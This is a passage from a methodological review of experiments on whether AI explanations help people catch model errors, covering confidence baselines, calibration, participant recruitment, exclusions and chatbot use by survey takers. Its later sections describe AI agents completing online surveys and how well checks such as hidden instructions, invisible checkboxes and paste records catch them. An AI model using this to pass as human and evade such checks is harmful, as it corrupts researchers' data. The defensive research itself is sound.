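An empty explanation adds no information, but a random one, such as an explanation taken from another case or a heatmap on the wrong part of a photo, gives people something false that they may notice. A random explanation can therefore make people underrate the model, as the highlighted backgrounds did in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, and could lower their trust below what it would be with no explanation. If the tested explanation then does better than the random one, the reason may be that the random one made people's judgments worse. Researchers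 can check this by also including a condition with no explanation.

### Comparing explanations with the model's confidence

A confidence score is a demanding comparison because it is easy to display and can already warn people about doubtful answers. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that some explanations did better than a confidence score. The model answered factual questions that people had typed into Google by finding a Wikipedia passage and picking out a few words. More than 500 people on Mechanical Turk, 75 in each of seven groups, accepted or rejected its answers to 40 questions. Half of the answers were right.

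Five groups heard the answers in a synthetic voice, as they would from a voice assistant, and two read them on a screen. The explanation was the sentence containing the answer, the whole passage around it, or a one-sentence summary that the researchers wrote. Everyone who got an explanation also got the model's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article.

| What participants got | Judgements correct | Wrong answers accepted |
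|---|---|---|
| Spoken: answer alone | 57.2% | not stated |
| Spoken: answer and confidence | 68.1% | 40% |
| Spoken: with the passage | 70.4% | not stated |
| Spoken: with the summary | 71.3% | not stated |
| Spoken: with the sentence | 75.6% | 34% |
| On screen: with the sentence | 74.7% | 32% |
| On screen: with the passage | 77.6% | 30% |

People scored 7.5 points higher when they heard the sentence of explanation than when they heard only the answer and its confidence score, a significant gain, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. If the researchers had compared the sentence only with the bare answer, they would have measured a gain of 18.4 points, more than half of it due to the confidence score. The spoken passage, which lasted 30 to 40 seconds, was not significantly better than the confidence score alone. People scored highest when they read the passage on screen, but no group saw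 only the answer and confidence score on screen. Comparing the on-screen passage with the spoken confidence score therefore mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of reading instead of listening.

The choice of questions also favoured the explanations, because the researchers removed cases in which the model gave the right answer but supported it with irrelevant text. For the question of who plays Oscar in *The Office*, for example, the only evidence given was that Oscar Nuñez is a Cuban-American actor and comedian. In ordinary use, such evidence would lead some people to reject a right answer. González and colleagues say that these cases were less frequent, so removing them probably does not account for the whole benefit, but including them would have reduced it.

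We can calculate from the table that people who heard the one-sentence explanation accepted about 85% of right answers, and people who heard only the model's confidence accepted about 76%. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would score about 83% and 75%. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would score 90%. Whether checking is then worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

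Even the better explanations misled people. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the model answered 30. The evidence was a sentence stating that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Many participants accepted 30, although they had just heard or read the right answer in that sentence.

### When people and model are equally accurate

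Bansal and colleagues also used confidence as the baseline and found no benefit from explanations. They started from eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, but in all of them the model alone would have done better. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model was right 87.0% of the time.

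When the model is that much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their score, including an explanation that only persuades or an instruction to obey. The researchers therefore looked for *complementary performance*, where people and model together do better than either alone. To leave room for this improvement, they chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Someone who copies such a model does no better than someone who ignores it, so people can improve only by following it on the right questions.

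The researchers used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the US law school admission test. In trial runs, people working alone were right on 87%, 85% and 67% of these, respectively. The researchers picked reviews and questions on which the model, a fine-tuned version of a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, scored 84%, 84% and 65%. About 100 people took part in each condition. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases that supported the model's answer. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book.

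On all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and confidence did better than people alone or the model alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for a new group working alone. Accuracy was 88% when explanations were added, and no explanation significantly improved results on any task compared with showing the answer and confidence alone. Phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than the automatic highlights.

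The steady average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right. On beer reviews and logic questions, it also made them less accurate when the model was wrong, because they still followed the model. To counter this, the researchers showed people an argument for the second-best answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but they did not become significantly more accurate, since someone who distrusts an answer still has to find the right one.

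González and colleagues suggest that their result differed because a sentence from Wikipedia gives people knowledge they lacked, which can be enough to confirm or refute the answer to a factual question. People judging a review already have everything they need on the screen, and a highlighted phrase such as "the smell was delicious" doesn't establish that the review is positive if the next phrase complains about the taste. This explanation fits both experiments, but they also differed in the task, the share of wrong answers and the use of speech, so neither can confirm it.

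People and a model with equal accuracy may fail on the same questions, which limits how much they can help each other. Few of the book reviews were both hard for people and judged correctly by the model. The model's help raised people's accuracy on the book reviews by only 2.2% in relative terms, compared with 20.1% on the logic questions.

Matching also makes the experiment less realistic. Current language models are far more accurate than RoBERTa, so to match them to lay people a researcher must pick unusually hard questions or weaken the model, as Kruschel and colleagues did for bike rentals. A matched experiment can test whether an explanation improves judgement, but it can't predict how people would do with a model that is more accurate than they are. To find that out, the researcher has to use the stronger model, compare people's scores with the score they would get by accepting every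 answer, and analyse the wrong answers separately.

### How good the confidence baseline is

A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so both research teams corrected the confidence scores before showing them to participants. González and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen to bring the stated confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Without this correction, an explanation may help participants more than the confidence score only because the score was misleading.

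In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much harm an AI's miscalibrated confidence does. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

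| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. That is large compared with the 7.5 points by which the spoken sentence beat calibrated confidence in the question-answering experiment. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a 7.5-point benefit over uncorrected confidence scores would not be convincing.

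Fewer than 30% of the people with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognised that it was miscalibrated. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 other people about the miscalibration and showed them how well the AI did on practice photos. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also came to distrust the AI's suggestions and rejected good ones, so their results did not improve significantly. Warning people about a bad confidence score therefore does not replace correcting it.

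In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and then advice from a simulated AI that was right half of the time and described its confidence as high, medium or low. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated". But they called an item calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, so on those items the confidence label was practically enough for people to decide whether to accept the advice.

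Ordinary calibration doesn't ensure that confidence scores help people identify wrong answers. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. People in this experiment benefited from something closer to *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The comparison also used different puzzles for the two kinds of item, always in the same order, which Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the result.

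Even perfectly calibrated scores can differ in how much they help. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess. The probabilities were perfectly calibrated for three of the four groups, and the researchers controlled which cards people saw. In one group, people tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's probability suggested, and too many when it had fewer. Their own impression of the pile therefore tended to mislead them about whether the AI's probability was too low or too high.

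The AI helped this group least. When their first guess was not the best one for that pile, players in the other two groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in this group. Adjusting the AI's figures to account for people's own confidence recovered only about 2 points. A researcher who finds that an explanation beat calibrated confidence has therefore shown this only for one group of people and one set of problems. The same confidence scores could be a stronger or weaker comparison condition where people's own hunches are different.

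## Recruiting, screening and paying online participants

Many of the experiments described so far recruited people through a website that pays for short tasks. The researcher posts an advert stating the task's length and pay. People who qualify read a consent form, complete some training and answer questions that test whether they understood it. They then judge the model's answers and receive their payment. The whole process often takes less than half an hour. Some people leave at each step, and researchers remove others, so the people in the final analysis can differ a good deal from those who saw the advert.

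### Platforms and eligibility filters

Several of the older experiments, including HIVE, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Many academic researchers have since moved to Prolific, which caters to them, or to CloudResearch.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms and scored them on seven measures of behaviour. Direct panels, which recruit and keep their own participants, gave better data than hybrid platforms on nearly every measure. Hybrid platforms did better than marketplaces, which pool people from many suppliers. Direct panels charged more per person but cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

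Prolific, which runs a direct panel, funded the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But other researchers have reached compatible results. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others.

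*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that people on MTurk were working together or using several accounts.

Some of MTurk's data-quality problems predate chatbots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that CloudResearch co-founder Leib Litman and his team studied MTurk accounts with a history of bad data between 2018 and 2023. Although the surveys were meant for Americans, 96% of the people behind these accounts used Indian English names for objects they were shown, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews showed that the supposed bots were people, many of whom spoke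 little English. The team also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk accounts.

HIVE and several of the other experiments in earlier sections date from those years. Their participants could not have asked a modern chatbot, but some may have clicked at random, which pulls every score towards chance and makes the differences between explanations look smaller than they are. Some scores are high enough to limit how many participants can have done this. In HIVE's study of heatmaps for birds, people picked the correct candidate 71.2% of the time when the model was right. Random clicking would give 25%, so at most 38% of those participants can have been clicking at random, even if all the others were perfect. ProtoTree's score of 33.8% is too close to chance to set a useful limit.

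An eligibility filter hides the advert from people who do not meet the researcher's conditions. A common condition is a minimum approval rate, the share of someone's past submissions that researchers accepted. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of decisions in psychological tasks, required 90%, along with US residence and fluent English. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) required 99% and at least 100 completed tasks. Such filters shut out newcomers and leave practised survey-takers, who have seen many attention checks. They also guarantee little, since Xu and Malkin required more than 98% on both platforms and still got very different data from the two.

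Filters can also change who counts as a non-expert. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) admitted only people who used an AI assistant at least once a month. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew on a Prolific pool of "AI taskers" experienced in testing models. Both choices suited those studies, but a test of whether explanations help the general public would need to include people who have never noticed a chatbot make a mistake. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues admitted everyone and asked about their background. The average answer fell between having heard of machine learning and knowing the basics.

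### Consent, training and comprehension questions

Before recruiting anyone, researchers at most universities must get approval from an ethics board, which checks the risks, the pay and the consent form. The form tells participants what they will do, what data the researchers will record and that they can withdraw. It has to mention any recording of keystrokes or mouse movements, as Xu and Malkin's form did. People who dislike being recorded can leave at this point, and the published count of participants may not include them.

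The next step is to train participants. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues explained each method without jargon, writing "photo" instead of "image" and "previously-seen photos" instead of "training set". Participants then saw the explanation for one right answer and one wrong answer, and could reread the description at any time. The example of a wrong answer matters because people who have only seen the model succeed have little reason to look for errors. Training takes time and attention, so if only the explanation group receives it, that group may do better because it is warmed up. The baseline group therefore needs training of similar length.

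Comprehension questions check whether participants understand the task. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026), an auction experiment on Prolific, participants had to correctly answer questions about the scoring before they could bid. This keeps out people who would respond without understanding the task, but it also keeps out weak readers, who use AI products too, so the results may be too optimistic for the public as a whole.

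The bias is worse when the question is about the explanation, such as what the red areas on a heatmap mean. The experiment then measures how much heatmaps help people who already understand them. A researcher who wants to know how much heatmaps help everyone can ask the question but keep the participants who get it wrong, and report results for both groups.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item that anyone reading will get right, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a certain line. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who studies online data, told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of responses are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. But he warned that even people who are trying hard have lapses, so one failed check does not make someone's data worthless. Removing people after one failure mostly excludes tired or distracted participants, and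 users in that state are also likely to miss a model's errors.

The share of participants that researchers remove varies widely, even on one platform. All five studies in the table recruited on Prolific and appeared in 2026. In one of them, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people decided whether to hand tasks over to an AI.

| Study | Before exclusions | Kept | Reasons for exclusion |
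|---|---|---|---|
| *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* | 1,396 | 1,395 | Automated responding |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 424 | 420 | Failed attention checks |
| *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* | 293 | 240 | Failed comprehension checks (18), broke integrity rules (35) |
| *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* | 343 | 240 | Mainly missing logs and delays longer than intended |
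| *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* | 614 | 315 | Failed attention and authenticity checks |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because the comprehension questions had already turned people away before the auction. The 49% loss of participants in the bottom row is alarming. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* attributes it to the growing number of automated agents on such platforms, but this is hard to reconcile with Gordon and colleagues' finding that agents produced at most 1% of responses on any platform except MTurk. Either the strict checks removed many real people, or many real people were using AI to help them. Either way, the study was left with little more than half of the roughly 600 valid responses that the researchers had calculated they needed to detect differences of 5 percentage points reliably.

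### Pay and bonuses

HIVE's study of GradCAM heatmaps in the distinction task cost $70 for 50 participants paid $12 an hour. The GradCAM studies took 6.9 minutes on average, which works out to $69 at that rate. ProtoPNet's longer explanations took 13.6 minutes, so the same number of participants would cost about $136. Kim and colleagues cite the $70 to show that testing explanations with people is cheap, and argue that the real obstacles are the time and skill needed to design the study.

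Flat pay rewards participants for rushing. At $12 an hour, a seven-minute task pays $1.40. A participant who reads everything earns the advertised rate, but one who clicks at random and finishes in two minutes earns the equivalent of $42 an hour. The researcher has to rely on attention checks and participants' conscientiousness to counter this incentive.

A bonus for each correct judgement gives participants a reason to read carefully only if it is large enough. Suppose a participant has 40 answers to judge, half of them wrong. By guessing, they would judge 20 correctly, and by spending five more minutes reading carefully, they would judge 28 correctly. At 5 cents per correct judgement, the eight extra correct judgements earn them 40 cents, or $4.80 an hour for the added time, which is less than they could earn on another task. At 20 cents, they earn an extra $1.60, or $19.20 an hour.

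In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants received a base payment of £2.25 and a bonus of up to £3, so they could earn more from accuracy than from taking part. The bonus also gave them a motive to cheat, because it rewarded correct answers however they got them. Participants broke the integrity rules in 35 of the 293 submissions, for instance by trying to access the solutions stored behind the web page, but nothing shows that the bonus caused this.

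If participants earn a bonus for each correct judgement and most of the AI's answers are right, accepting every answer may be a sensible strategy. Johnson's experiment showed that higher stakes do not always make people more careful. Researchers can also pay participants for reporting their confidence honestly, but this requires a different bonus formula.

Hourly rates in recent studies range from Prolific's minimum of $8.17 in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* to £15 in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Checks excluded half the participants in the lower-paying study and 1% in the higher-paying one, but the studies used different checks and participant pools, so this is weak evidence about the effect of pay. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with about 4,000 planned participants, varies the base payment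 to measure its effect on AI use.

Paying people fairly when they leave early also protects the data, because someone who expects to lose all their pay after failing a check has more reason to hide a misunderstanding or lie about using AI. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), researchers paid £0.75 to people they screened out, and raised the payment for one group when the task took longer than advertised.

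### Fixing exclusions in advance

Researchers have to decide whether to exclude participants after one failed check or two, whether to set the minimum time at one minute or two, whether to drop people who left the page, and whether to drop people who gave the same response throughout. These four choices produce 16 versions of the data. When the effect of an explanation is only a few percentage points, one version may well show a significant benefit by chance. Researchers can guard against this by registering their exclusion rules before collecting data. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* registered its rules in advance and kept to them, although this meant discarding nearly half the sample.

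Some common rules for excluding participants are unsuitable for experiments on judgement, even when researchers fix them in advance. In an ordinary survey, a researcher would drop anyone who ticked the same box 40 times. But a participant who accepts all 40 of an AI's answers may be overrelying on the AI rather than being inattentive, and removing such people makes the group seem better at catching errors than it was. Minimum times have a similar fault because they can exclude people who skip the explanation and trust the answer, which the experiment should detect.

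Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. Suppose two groups of 100 each contain 80 careful people, who judge 70% of answers correctly, and 20 careless people, who judge 50% correctly. The explanation has no effect on accuracy, so both groups average 66%. But the explanation group has more to read, and all 20 of its careless people fail the attention checks, compared with only five in the baseline group. Once those people are excluded, the explanation group averages 70% and the baseline group about 67%, so the explanation appears to improve accuracy by about 3 points.

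Participants who quit partway create the same problem, even if the researcher does nothing. In HIVE, the ProtoPNet studies took twice as long as the heatmap studies. If impatient people quit long tasks more often, those who finish a long task will be more patient, on average, than those who finish a short one.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* shows how a reasonable exclusion rule can affect conditions unequally. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI assistant that replied after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then dropped anyone whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. This allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the fastest condition and 4 seconds in the slowest, so a poor internet connection was much more likely to disqualify someone in the fastest condition. The six final groups were similar in size, with 38 to 42 people each, but they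 could still have contained different kinds of people.

Researchers can avoid most of the bias from excluding participants by running comprehension and attention checks before random assignment. For losses after assignment, they can report how many people each group lost and repeat the analysis with everyone they assigned. If the explanation helps only when the excluded participants are left out, the exclusions may have produced the apparent benefit.

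### Why a chatbot undermines these experiments

An experiment with non-experts assumes that they cannot check the model's answer on their own. Participants can get around this by pasting an exam problem or uploading a photo of a bird into another chatbot and comparing its reply with the answer on the screen. Their response then reflects whether the two models agree and provides little evidence about the explanation.

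Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a clause in real contracts and asked readers to predict what it said. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, so a lay participant who consulted one would have appeared more accurate than the lawyers.

Some participants in every condition, including the baseline, follow a chatbot's answers instead of judging for themselves, and this can hide a real effect. Suppose people judge 50% of answers correctly without an explanation and 60% with one, and a chatbot gets 88% right. If a fifth of each group follows the chatbot, the groups score 57.6% and 65.6%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

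Chatbot use hides more of the benefit of explanations if participants who don't get one feel more need for help. If 30% of the baseline group and 10% of the explanation group use the chatbot, the groups score 61.4% and 62.8%, leaving a measured benefit of only 1.4 percentage points. Random assignment does not prevent this, because participants decide whether to use the chatbot after they see their condition.

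### How common AI use is

The review *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026) distinguishes three problems. In partial mediation, a person takes part but gets help from a language model. In full delegation, an AI agent that can read pages and click by itself completes the study. In spillover, people behave differently because they suspect AI is involved, even if it is not. Much of the disagreement about how common these problems are comes from researchers counting different things.

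Partial mediation is the more common of the first two. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that 34% of participants on a large platform reported using a language model for open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, who pasted into every open question, or who admitted to using AI. This identified 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk as likely AI users. Xu and Malkin could not verify who had used AI, and some of the MTurk participants may have claimed it while clicking at random.

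Estimates of full delegation conflict more sharply. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that took surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to stop it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a platform, building up an account history and staying undetected across many studies. The objection is fair, because Westwood did not measure how many agents are taking surveys.

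Gordon and colleagues tried to count the AI agents completing online surveys. In a preliminary trial, their detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. It then flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged MTurk responses were poor, whereas language models did better than people on nearly every measure, so Gordon suspects the responses came from older, simple scripted bots.

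*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports much higher figures from seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers had verified in person. The Association for Psychological Science reports rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk.

| Source | What the researchers counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
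|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses flagged as automated | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | People who failed AI tests | about 40% | 6% (Prolific), 10% (CloudResearch) |
| Xu and Malkin | People flagged for AI-assisted writing | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |

False alarms may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. If online participants fail the tests by mistake as often as the verified people did, the 6% on Prolific falls to about 4%. People at home are probably less attentive than people tested in person, which would lower the figure further. One weakness of the low figures is that Prolific created the detector, and Retraction Watch quotes Westwood's complaint that outsiders cannot test it. Rothschild and colleagues make the same complaint about Westwood's agent, whose code is not public. Two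 members of Rothschild's group have worked for Prolific or advised it, and Litman's company also sells access to participants.

On current evidence, few participants on the better platforms are fully automated, but perhaps one in ten or more uses AI for some answers. AI use may be more common in experiments on judging AI outputs. Gordon and colleagues saw signs of it particularly on open-ended and difficult questions, and these experiments deliberately use questions that non-experts cannot answer alone.

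### How well the checks work

Standard checks are poor at catching participants who use AI. Xu and Malkin's comprehension question was easy for every chatbot they tried, yet only 67.4% of the people they suspected of using AI got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. They attribute this to people using AI for the writing and clicking carelessly through the rest. Comprehension questions therefore remove some AI users, but only because those users are careless. Excluding people who finish too quickly doesn't help, because the suspected AI users typically took longer than the others, about ten minutes compared with six.

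Rilla, Werner and colleagues added several checks to a Prolific study after 45% of their pilot participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) later had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*). The table shows how often each check flagged the Prolific participants, whose true status was unknown, and how often it caught the agents, averaged over all nine.

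| Check | Prolific participants flagged | Agent runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reCAPTCHA score for how human a visitor seems | 2.7% | 34% |
| Record of attempts to copy or paste | 4.7% | 22% |
| Instruction hidden from people but readable by software | 1.6% | 0–56%, depending on how it was hidden |
| Invisible checkbox that only software would tick | not used | 59% |
| Picture question based on a visual illusion | not used | 14% |
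| Asking whether the participant used AI | not used | 6% |

No single check caught every agent, but reCAPTCHA, paste records and the best of the hidden instructions would together have caught all 360 runs. This is encouraging, although nobody had adapted these agents to get past the checks. The checks also gave conflicting results for people. Only two of the 16 Prolific participants who followed a hidden instruction had a low reCAPTCHA score.

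Written answers separated the agents from humans best. Xu and Malkin saw similar signs when people used chatbots. Asked who they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one person among all the other participants. Relying on written answers is difficult in experiments on judgement, where participants mostly click yes or no. Researchers can add a few written questions, such as why a participant rejected a particular answer.

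Checks for AI agents will miss many participants who consult a chatbot and then enter their answers themselves. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports that its researchers were confident their comprehension test had stopped bots, but acknowledges that someone asking a chatbot on a second device is much harder to detect.

Suspicion based on patterns in the data can also be mistaken. Researchers had reported signs of bots in the response times of a Prolific study. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that those signs were not enough to show that bots had taken part.

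### Reducing AI use

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, the share of suspected AI users fell from 8% to zero, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference of four people could be chance. Veselovsky and colleagues, cited by Rilla, Werner and colleagues, found that up to 24% of people still used a model after being asked not to. Still, the request takes almost no effort to add, and it also deters some AI agents. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Anthropic's browser agent completed the survey in 17 of 30 runs without the request but refused in all 30 runs with it.

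Blocking copy and paste on MTurk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use. Rilla, Werner and colleagues caution that heavy-handed warnings can make participants suspicious, which could change the judgements under study in an experiment about trusting AI.

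Celebi and colleagues suggest running a short preliminary study with many people, then inviting only those who gave good data to the main study. Because this selection happens before random assignment, it cannot make the groups unequal. But it makes the sample more conscientious than the public, so the results may overstate how carefully ordinary users check a model's answers.

The task can also make a chatbot less useful. Johnson's invented bone disease exists only in the experiment's tutorial, so a chatbot would have no information about it unless the participant gave it the tutorial. In HIVE, participants chose between heatmaps without species names, a task that is harder to give to a chatbot than a factual question. But these tasks are further from ordinary use, where people judge answers about real diseases and named birds.

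*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* instead let its participants search the internet and use other AI tools, provided that they did not rely on AI alone. This may be closer to how people will check answers in future. It is also a harder test of an explanation, which has to add something to what a search or a second chatbot already provides, rather than only be more helpful than an answer shown without one.

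## Asking participants how confident they are

Many researchers also ask participants how confident they are, because one participant may accept a model's answer with certainty and another on a guess. Their ratings can reveal effects that don't show up in their decisions, such as when an explanation moves someone from 55% to 90% sure of an answer they would have accepted anyway. But researchers often use "confidence" for both how sure participants are of the model's answer and how sure they are of their own decision.

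### Confidence in the model and confidence in oneself

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Prolific participants questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them for the probability that the model's answer was right. If the question was multiple-choice, participants then picked an answer themselves. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which stronger models have since replaced.

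In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 participants read a short description of a person and decide whether that person had passed a course or earned more than a certain income. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, in most conditions with a written explanation. After choosing, they rated their confidence in their own choice from 1 ("No Confidence") to 7 ("Full Confidence").

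In a yes-or-no task, participants' confidence in the model's answer and their confidence in their own answer determine each other. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is right should reject its answer and be 90% confident in doing so. This no longer holds with four options. If the model picks A, and a participant gives A a 10% chance and considers B, C and D equally likely, they will be 90% sure that the model is wrong but only 30% sure of whichever answer they choose instead. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that reflected the model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve.

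People's confidence in their own decisions is almost the same as their confidence in the model when they follow its answer, which they did 82% of the time in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The difference matters when people reject the model's answer, which is also when they might catch an error. Suppose one participant accepts ten wrong answers and another rejects them, both with the same high confidence. Their average confidence in their own decisions is the same, but one has very high confidence in the model and the other has very low confidence in it.

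An experiment on whether explanations help people judge a model's answers needs to measure participants' confidence in those answers. Measuring their confidence in their own decisions is useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether they know when to get a second opinion.

### Words, ratings and percentages

Researchers can compare confidence directly with accuracy if participants give it as a percentage. If someone gives each of 20 answers a 70% chance of being right, about 14 should be right, and if only 10 are, the person was overconfident. A rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular share of right answers. Even the bottom of the scale is ambiguous, because in a yes-or-no task "No Confidence" could mean that the participant was guessing or was almost sure the answer was wrong. Percentages work for participants' confidence in the model and in themselves, provided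 that researchers compare the first with the model's accuracy and the second with the participants' own.

Marusich and colleagues used a seven-point scale, so they could only test whether people were right more often when they gave higher ratings. They call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination. For example, one group might be right 75% of the time at a rating of 3 and 95% at a rating of 7, while another is right 50% and 70% of the time at the same ratings. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points per step in both groups, but people in the second group are wrong 30% of the time when they are fully confident.

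Verbal scales, with options such as "fairly sure" and "very sure", are easy to use but even vaguer. One participant may say "fairly sure" when they are 60% confident and another when they are 85% confident. If the researcher assigns people to groups at random, words and ratings can show that an explanation made people more confident, but not whether they ended up too confident.

Percentages are harder for participants to give, and some will enter 50% to mean "no idea". Careful wording can help. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide to measuring beliefs in economics experiments, recommends asking for the probability that one random person cooperated in a game, instead of the share of people who did. Participants may consider many shares possible, and it is unclear whether they should report the average, the middle or the most likely one. For the same reason, "How likely is this answer to be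 right?" is a better question than "What share of the model's answers are right?"

### Betting on a judgement

Another approach is to ask participants to bet money on their judgments. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. For each answer, participants decided whether it was right and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the AI had been right, and won or lost the amount they bet. Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted the money to make people think carefully. They considered stated confidence inadequate for paid online participants, partly because what people report can differ from what they do.

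The chance to win more money also led participants to look up the answers when the researchers tried real trivia questions. The final version used invented questions, such as which painting someone had discovered in a hidden vault in 2020, so participants had little information except the confidence score.

For one group, the researchers made the AI give five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence after ten ordinary questions. The AI then returned to normal for the remaining 45. People in this group bet about 5 cents on average and made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw these errors. Seeing five right answers given with very low confidence did less harm.

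The way the researchers generated the scores probably contributed to the size of this effect. On ordinary questions, right answers had confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right until the five errors appeared. Even a well-calibrated real model gets some answers wrong at 80% confidence, and people who had already seen a few of these errors might react less strongly to five more.

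Dhuliawala and colleagues use bet size to measure trust in the AI, but people were betting on their own decisions. By that measure, someone who bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong would count as trusting it fully. In this experiment, the bets are better read as a measure of trust in the confidence scores, which people used both to accept answers and to reject them.

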